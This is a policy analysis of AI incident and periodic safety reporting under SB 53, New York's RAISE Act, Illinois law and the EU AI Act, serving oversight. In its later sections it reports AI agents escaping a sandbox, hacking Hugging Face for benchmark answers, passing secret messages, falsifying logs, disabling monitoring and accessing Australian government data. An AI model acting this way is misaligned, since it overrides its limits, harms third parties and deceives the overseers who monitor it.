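The administration came closer to a compulsory demand in October 2026, when its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report security incidents and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the government did not say how it would monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose. The demand is for reports when incidents occur, not periodic reports.

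The best-known AI bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December, one of the FRONTIER Act's authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *United States*, Tam's late-November survey of frontier AI rules, found that none of the mandatory federal proposals had become law. As of early December 2026, therefore, no published federal rule requires AI developers to report on their training or safety measures at fixed intervals, whether or not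 they have anything to report.

The pending bill most like the 2024 proposal is S. 5601, which two senators introduced on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI, if they or the developers of the models they use have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would report their security measures and any material security incidents when they bid, and recertify the information at least every 90 days.

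Recertification would partly serve as a nil return, because a supplier would have to file even if nothing had changed. It would also avoid the main weakness of the 2024 design, because the Pentagon knows who its suppliers are and would have a list of expected filers without waiting for first notifications. But the bill deals with the security of models rather than the size of training runs, and a developer that neither sought large Pentagon contracts nor supplied a company that did would not have to file.

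## Regular safety reports under state and EU law

No federal rule is in force, so American developers' regular reporting duties come from state law. California's requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. All three states require reports on the risks of models that companies use internally, but none requires regular reports on training runs, which were the core of the 2024 federal proposal. The European Union requires a notice about training, but only once for each model. Most of the EU's regular reporting requirements apply only to companies that have signed a voluntary code.

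### California's quarterly summary

One sentence of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. In the incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A developer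 that studies whether an internal model could cause $200 million of damage can leave that study out of the summary.

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it assesses risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. For example, a developer might assess whether an unreleased model that writes and tests the company's own software could make harmful changes that the people and programs monitoring it would miss.

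The legislature did not specify what the summary must contain, whereas it listed four items that the incident reporting form must include, among them the date and the reasons the event qualifies. A developer therefore decides how much detail to give in the summary and does not have to attach the assessment itself. The ban on misleading statements sets a loose minimum, since a very short summary could mislead by omission. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the act has no matching rule for the assessments behind a confidential summary.

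SB 53 also leaves the schedule loose. It gives no filing dates, does not define "reasonable", and gives Cal OES no power to approve or refuse a schedule. A developer might file once a year. It might instead write to Cal OES that it will send each summary within 30 days of finishing an assessment, which would make the report event-triggered rather than periodic. A court could decide that this isn't a schedule, but only if someone brought a case.

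### A quarter without an assessment

Suppose a developer assesses a new model in February, before its staff start to use it widely, and makes no further assessment until October. The developer clearly owes Cal OES a summary of the February assessment, but its obligations for April to June and for July to September are much less clear because SB 53 does not mention nil returns.

The phrase "every three months" supports the argument that the developer must file anyway, because it reads like an instruction to file on a timetable. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature found that the government needs timely and accurate information from developers, which Cal OES does not get when a developer sends nothing for a quarter.

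The argument against requiring a nil return is that a developer with no assessment has nothing to summarise. "Any" is a natural word to use for an assessment that may not exist. The penalty clause applies to a developer that fails to transmit a document the act requires, and the act describes no document to send after a quarter without an assessment. The Commerce Department had also written a nil return into its proposed federal rule a year earlier, and California's legislators did not copy it. On balance, a developer that made no assessment probably does not have to file anything, and the Attorney General would have a hard time winning a penalty against it.

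The statute requires a developer to send only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use. Some accounts make the duty sound stricter. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a duty to periodically send an assessment of any such risks, which would require a company to produce an assessment every period.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarise an assessment even when it finds little or no danger. The developer might argue that such an assessment was not "of catastrophic risk", since the definition covers only material risks. But the part of SB 53 that sets up the confidential channel refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which plainly includes those with reassuring results. Such a summary is not a nil return, which under SB 53 would state that nobody had made an assessment.

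Official guidance doesn't resolve the doubt. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the reporting portal, lists periodic summaries "of any assessments" among the things to submit and reproduces the statutory sentence, but gives no instructions for a quarter without an assessment. Cal OES could add a nil option to the portal's form, and cautious companies would probably use it. Making nil reports compulsory would probably need a new law, because SB 53 authorises Cal OES to make regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules that can stand in for California's.

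A developer's own safety framework offers a partial remedy. The developer must follow the framework it publishes, which must cover how it reviews assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Cal OES can read each framework and work out roughly when an assessment, and therefore a summary, should exist. A company that promises to assess internal risks every quarter will have something to summarise every quarter, while one that promises an assessment only for each new model can lawfully leave long gaps. This remedy depends on companies making specific promises, and SB 53 sets no minimum frequency, so a company that wants fewer filings can commit to fewer assessments.

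The yearly review of the framework has a similar weakness. A developer must publish a materially changed framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but it does not have to announce a review that changed nothing. Someone looking at the website therefore cannot tell whether an unchanged framework has been reviewed.

### Who sees the summaries

Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know what they contain. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, but the act does not expressly give that office a copy. The act lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but that provision does not cover the summaries. A state lawyer investigating a developer could probably show a need to know, but a legislator working on a new AI bill might not be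 able to.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but it has no duty to review the summaries. It also does not have to use the summaries in the annual report it must produce from 2027, which covers only incidents.

According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries to Cal OES. Because California's constitution protects public access to official documents, the Legislature had to justify keeping the summaries confidential. It found that they, like incident reports and employees' reports, may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

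There is a serious reason to keep the summaries confidential. A frank summary might explain how well an unreleased model finds flaws in other companies' software, or which of the developer's monitoring systems it evaded. Publishing this would help attackers and perhaps competitors. A company that expected publication would also write more guardedly, and Cal OES would learn less. This second point assumes that companies write frankly when their summaries are confidential. SB 53 does little to ensure that they do, because it does not specify what a summary must contain.

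One argument against keeping the summaries secret is that agencies may lack the staff to scrutinise them well. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the study that influenced SB 53, told CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, that the law's practical effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they receive. Journalists and researchers can help make up for a thinly staffed agency by reading the frameworks that developers publish, but they cannot read the summaries or compare what a company tells the state about its internal models with what it tells the public.

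Secrecy also makes it harder for the law to achieve its purpose. As Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, with companies disclosing what they know and public bodies verifying it. Outsiders have the least evidence about internal use. The summaries will do little to inform later policy if they stay within one office and the annual report leaves them out even in anonymised form.

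The Legislature's reasoning supports withholding the contents of the summaries, but not hiding whether they exist. Cal OES could publish a list showing which developers had filed, for which period, and whether they had made an assessment. Competitors might learn that a company had no important new model in internal use, which would do the company little commercial harm, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. SB 53 neither requires nor clearly forbids such a list. Its exemption from the public records law covers reports of assessments, so a log of filing dates may fall outside the exemption.

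### New York

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of the text of California's SB 53. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), the governor's amendments brought the act closer to SB 53 but left some differences. Like SB 53, the act requires developers to send a summary of "any assessment" every three months, so it is also unclear whether they must report when they have no assessment to summarize.

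New York gives its regulator more control over timing. A developer that wants a different schedule must get the agreement of DIGIT, the state's AI office. The National Law Review reports that, under state guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the first reporting period runs from January to March 2027, the first summaries will be due by 30 April. On 1 May, officials could check the summaries they had received against the list of registered developers, but they could not tell whether a company that sent none had made no assessment or had missed the deadline.

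DIGIT can fix this without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and adopt rules to carry out the act. A short rule could require every registered developer to file each quarter and, if it had made no assessment, to say so and explain why. DIGIT could also make nil returns a condition of agreeing to a longer schedule.

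New York also allows the summaries to be shared more widely. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California would find it hard to participate fully because SB 53 does not expressly allow Cal OES to pass on the summaries, so New York might send more than it received.

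New York also exempts the summaries from public records requests, though its legislators seem to have made a drafting error. The exemption covers reports of internal-use assessments under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law puts the equivalent duty in the same section as the framework, so New York probably introduced the error when it rearranged the text. A court would very likely read the exemption as covering the summaries anyway, since section 1421 mentions no other report that fits the description.

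New York's other recurring duties, including the yearly framework review, closely follow California's. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California asks how they "approach" it, so a New York framework should give officials more to hold a company to. Besides incidents, DIGIT's annual report, due from January 2028, may include any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include anonymised findings from the summaries.

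Whether DIGIT does any of this will depend on its staff. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that the governor had just appointed Marc Gilman, the office's first full-time employee, to help run the programme, and that more employees would join in the coming months. Department of Financial Services employees with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on it.

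### Illinois

Illinois has the newest of the three laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, and some of its duties start a year later than the rest, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers will send their summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar duty in the signed law, to provide a written summary of any assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the agency accepts. As in New York, the developer can't set the schedule alone, and as in both other states, the law has no express nil return.

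In 2027, Illinois may require developers to send summaries of any assessments they make, a year before it requires them to have a safety framework that commits them to making assessments. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before the bill became law, starts the framework duty on 1 January 2028 but gives no separate starting date for the duty to send summaries. Most of the companies concerned already have frameworks because of California, so the gap may have little effect.

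From 2028, a large frontier developer must also hire an independent auditor each year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither of the other states requires this. Under the engrossed text, the audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the quarterly duty, so an auditor would check whether the developer sent its summaries and could ask about quarters when it sent none.

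The same Illinois text would let a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state act, provided the federal law had equivalent rules on incident reports and independent audits. The federal law would not need to require periodic reports, so developers who complied with it could stop filing quarterly summaries in Illinois. No federal law currently meets these conditions. California and New York allow federal law to replace only their incident-reporting rules, so the quarterly duty would continue there.

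A developer covered by all three laws will send up to twelve summaries a year, and it will probably write one text each quarter for all three offices. If it sent different versions, the differences would interest any official who could compare them. At present, only New York's law clearly allows its officials to share the summaries outside the state government.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a one-off notice for large training runs. Under Article 52, a provider (roughly, the developer that puts a model on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of it becoming known that the model will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they usually know before starting that a model will meet the threshold. If a company committed on 3 March to a run of 2 × 10^26 operations for a model it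 planned to sell in Europe, its notice would be due by 17 March. The American proposal would let it wait until 15 April.

The European notice therefore comes early, but no further report is due on a fixed date. The provider must supply the information that shows the model meets the threshold, and Article 52 does not require progress reports while training continues. A company with no such model does not have to send anything. If the Commission learns from another source about a model that nobody notified, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

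Regular reporting comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs agrees to write a safety framework covering its models above the threshold, and a report on each of those models that sets out the risks it assessed, the tests it ran and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code sets these intervals:

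- The signatory reassesses its framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework and of each update within five business days of confirming it.
- The signatory normally gives the AI Office the model report by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models on the market, it then provides an updated report at least every six months.

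A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed since the last update, if it meets the Code's criteria for being as safe as a reference model already judged safe, or if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month. The Code does not require a nil return stating which exception applies. Six months after a report, the AI Office may have neither an update nor an explanation, much like Cal OES after a quarter with no summary. But the AI Office is better placed to investigate, because it already holds the earlier report and can ask whether the model has changed.

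European model reports give officials more information than California's summaries do. They are full reports on named models, include evidence from testing, and cover more kinds of harm. CSIS notes that the EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation to the weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks that American state laws cover. But the model report is tied to putting a model on the EU market, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff may never have to write one. California's summaries cover these internal models.

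Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that has not signed must still send the Article 52 notice. Article 55 also requires it to evaluate its models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Article 53 requires it to keep technical documentation up to date, including the computation used in training, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The company must show by other adequate means that it meets its legal duties, but the Code's 12-month and six-month intervals do not bind it. The Commission can demand information from it at any time. Without a timetable, however, officials have to think to ask, and no missed deadline will alert them when a company has not reported.

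Much of this material stays confidential in Europe too. Signatories to the Code agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, whether or not they have signed the Code.

### The regimes side by side

Only the abandoned American proposal combined regular reports on training with an explicit nil return. The regimes now in force or about to start give officials more information about risk assessments and safety procedures, but much less about what companies are training each quarter.

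| | 2024 US proposal (never in force) | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs above 10^26, including those planned for the next six months, and large clusters | No regular report | No regular report | No regular report | Notice of each model above 10^25; training details on request |
| Safety measures | Results of red-team tests; security of training and weights | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; published framework | Same as California, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, with the framework and yearly audits from 2028 | Framework and model reports from signatories; other providers must show compliance by other means |
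| How often | Every quarter | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | Notice within two weeks; for signatories, framework assessed every 12 months and reports on top models updated every six, with exceptions |
| To whom | Bureau of Industry and Security | Cal OES | DIGIT | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European Commission and its AI Office |
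| Nil return | Yes, for seven quarters after the last notification | None in the text, and probably not required | None in the text, but DIGIT could add one by rule | None in the text | No |
| What becomes public | Nothing, unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defence | Frameworks, model transparency reports and a yearly report on incidents | Same as California, plus the list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus redacted audit reports | List of models with systemic risk, summaries of training content, and some summaries of signatories' documents |

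## Incident reports and the incidents they missed

Periodic reports can leave an authority unaware of an accident for months, so the same laws also require reports when certain incidents occur. California's requirement had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

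### From event to deadline

Under an event-triggered duty, someone at the developer discovers an event, and the developer decides whether it meets the legal definition. If it does, the developer must report it within a fixed time, usually counted from the discovery. The authority sees none of this until a report arrives.

California's reporting rules, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, give a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, but do not define discovery. A developer could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it knows that the event qualifies as one, which would let a slow internal inquiry postpone the deadline. The better reading is probably that the 15 days start when the developer learns of the event itself, since it may amend its report when it learns more and need not wait for all the facts.

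| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
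| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer sends California's 24-hour notice to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear. The rule also covers only critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts as one only if it has caused death or injury. Suppose an agent gets into a hospital's network and could shut down equipment at any moment, but has not yet hurt anyone. The 24-hour duty may not have begun unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes. The rule should not depend on the developer choosing to call the hospital anyway, as any sensible company would.

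The EU Code requires more follow-up after the first report than California does. According to the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. California asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and it makes amendments optional.

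Signatories to the Code must also look for incidents outside their own records, in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. This would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI learned about the attack from its victim.

### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

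- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

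Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Legislators chose this narrow scope. The California State Assembly records that amendments to the bill limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The narrow definition spares Cal OES reports of trivial events, but it also means the agency learns little from near misses, which are often the best warning of a serious accident. A model's escape from its developer's control exposes the same weakness whether the model then does nothing dangerous or injures someone.

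### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that the company had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

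The agents found a flaw in their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and reached the internet. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe an agent inferred that the platform might hold the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one of which exposed passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

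Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried it out. In a letter to the company on 4 August, a group of state attorneys general, including the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment really was isolated.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A spokesperson for the office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which published the article, that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

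Late in August, after the hearing, outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI limited the researchers to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings about the agents are detailed, but they can't establish when OpenAI's staff should have realised what was happening, which an authority would need to know to judge whether a report was late.

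### Applying the definition

Nothing published about the attack suggests the agents stole or altered OpenAI's model weights. They took credentials and datasets belonging to Hugging Face. Even if they had taken weights, the theft would have counted only if it had caused death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any injury.

Catastrophic risk fits the incident more closely, because models that had escaped their developer's control plainly carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But a catastrophic risk materialises only when the threatened mass casualties or billion-dollar damage occur. Access to five datasets, together with the cost of investigating it and repairing the systems, falls far short of that.

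The provision on loss of control does not apply because no one was injured. Even if someone had been, a developer could dispute whether it applied, because SB 53 does not define loss of control. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects to calling the attack a loss of control and distinguishes autonomy from a badly designed reward for a task that the developer assigned. A developer could use her distinction to claim that it had never lost control of a model that was pursuing its assigned goal, though this would be hard to maintain about agents that had left their sandbox and attacked another company.

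The remaining category, deception, does not require an injury. The agents falsified logs and communicated secretly, and both could count as deceptive techniques against OpenAI's monitoring. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude the attack. But the act's exclusion is narrower and applies only to behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that gets around the developer's controls. ExploitGym tests hacking, and OpenAI did not design the exercise to see whether agents would falsify their own logs, so the exclusion may not apply.

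The last condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that the agents were trying to get test answers and harmed nobody. An official could reply that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company and hid some of what they did, and that the same methods could do far more damage to a hospital or a power grid. Both positions are reasonable, and the act gives no test for choosing between them.

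Cal OES's conclusion is therefore clearly right about the provisions that require harm but debatable about deception. Snow also gave it before the outside researchers published their evidence about the logs. OpenAI could have amended a July report when that evidence came out, but it had not filed one, and SB 53 does not explicitly require a developer to reconsider a decision not to report.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 5 August, 15 days after its announcement. The deadline would have been 24 July under a 72-hour rule like New York's, and 26 July under the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, also counted from the announcement. OpenAI had told the public before any of these dates, so an earlier deadline would have added little here. A compulsory report, however, could have required OpenAI to answer questions that its announcement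 left unanswered.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack would have been reportable under SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested. Wiener is probably right, since the bill did not require the harm to have happened. But a developer would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, much as it must under SB 53's provision on deception.

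### Did OpenAI report voluntarily?

There is no public record of OpenAI sending Cal OES a voluntary report about the attack, but it could have sent one without the public knowing, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Snow's statement that the attack fell below the threshold is consistent with either possibility.

SB 53 does not make voluntary reporting easy. It encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold, but not lesser incidents involving larger models. The form has a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a company voluntarily reporting a lesser incident might have to answer that it doesn't. Members of the public can also use the reporting system, so a Hugging Face employee could have reported the attack, but Cal OES would not have had to review the report.

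At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The reports are confidential, so even the chair of the committee that oversees this area could not tell whether companies had sent in few reports because they had few incidents or because they were ignoring the law.

### The Attorney General's subpoena and lawsuit

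The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could also investigate incidents outside SB 53's definition. He had opened a formal investigation by early September, and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. OpenAI said that it looked forward to providing information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

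California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires the attack to have been a critical safety incident, so the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models carelessly without proving an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

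The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is true, a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have applied during the attack, even with a much wider definition of an incident.

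The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. International Business Times UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI knew of more than 50 that it had not made public.

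Those figures come from the state's account of what OpenAI told it, and no court has tested them. An incident of lost control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face, so the total does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks. The total also depends on what counts as one incident, since an attack by 700 agents could be one or 700. In a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes companies investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events.

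Even so, more than 80 is a striking number for a company that may not have owed Cal OES any incident reports. The state learned the number because the Attorney General investigated after a public scandal. It might never have asked a less prominent developer with a similar record the same questions.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of frustrating that investigation. It alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

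Two other events mentioned in the lawsuit may fit SB 53's definition better than the Hugging Face attack. The complaint says that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cited OpenAI's report in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents used deception to do this outside a test designed to elicit it, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is not public whether OpenAI made that decision, or what it concluded.

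OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80 in the replies quoted by NPR, CBS News and the Associated Press.

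His first point has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their systems, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund mentions in its complaint a false report to the Philadelphia police that press coverage attributed to an Anthropic model. But other laboratories' failures don't refute the charge that OpenAI withheld details of its own failures.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

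### The Australian Medicare case

The lawsuit also concerns an intrusion that took much longer to become known. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The data reportedly involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly discovered the access in August and told the Australian government in September. News organisations reported it on 23 September.

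An incident-reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the part of the delay that follows discovery. From June to August, OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done. Neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline could have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have.

OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until September. A reporting deadline could have shortened that delay, but how much depends on the exact dates, which could be as little as a day apart (31 August and 1 September). SB 53 would probably not have applied, because nobody has reported a death or injury from the access. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report to California rather than Australia, because the law's 15-day reporting duty does not require a developer to tell the victim.

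The early weeks matter most for an affected government, which needs to check its logs while they still exist and learn, before anyone misuses the data, which records an intruder opened. A report to another country's emergency office helps that government only if the office passes it on, and SB 53 does not mention sharing incident reports with foreign governments.

### Proposals for change

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for strengthening SB 53, according to Mission Local. The company has proposed that the law require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation. Such monitoring would address discovery, the step that failed in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases.

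Monitoring would need to cover the response to an alert as well as the alert itself. International Business Times UK describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to the complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an external chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, which would have satisfied a law that required only detection, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

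A monitoring rule alone would not change the definition of a reportable incident. A developer could detect every escape within minutes and still owe California no report, because nobody had died or been injured. The two reforms belong together, since a wider definition without monitoring would reward companies for detecting fewer incidents.

Newsom's administration published its own proposals on 18 November, two days after the lawsuit. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends expanding safety incident reporting and requiring companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

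The government drew up the proposals with academic and industry experts and consulted Cal OES, which had found that the July attack fell below the reporting threshold. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms, but it omits the most important detail, a new definition of a reportable incident. The recommendations are not yet law, and because Newsom leaves office in January 2027, whether they are enacted will depend largely on the Legislature and his successor.

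Newsom's spokeswoman told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolved. But the act's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover "critical safety incident", so changing that definition will take new legislation.

A reasonable new definition would include any unauthorised access by a developer's model to someone else's system, whether or not anyone was hurt. It is easier for a developer to establish that an agent entered another company's server than to decide whether the event increased catastrophic risk. This definition would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Australian websites, along with most of those in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint.

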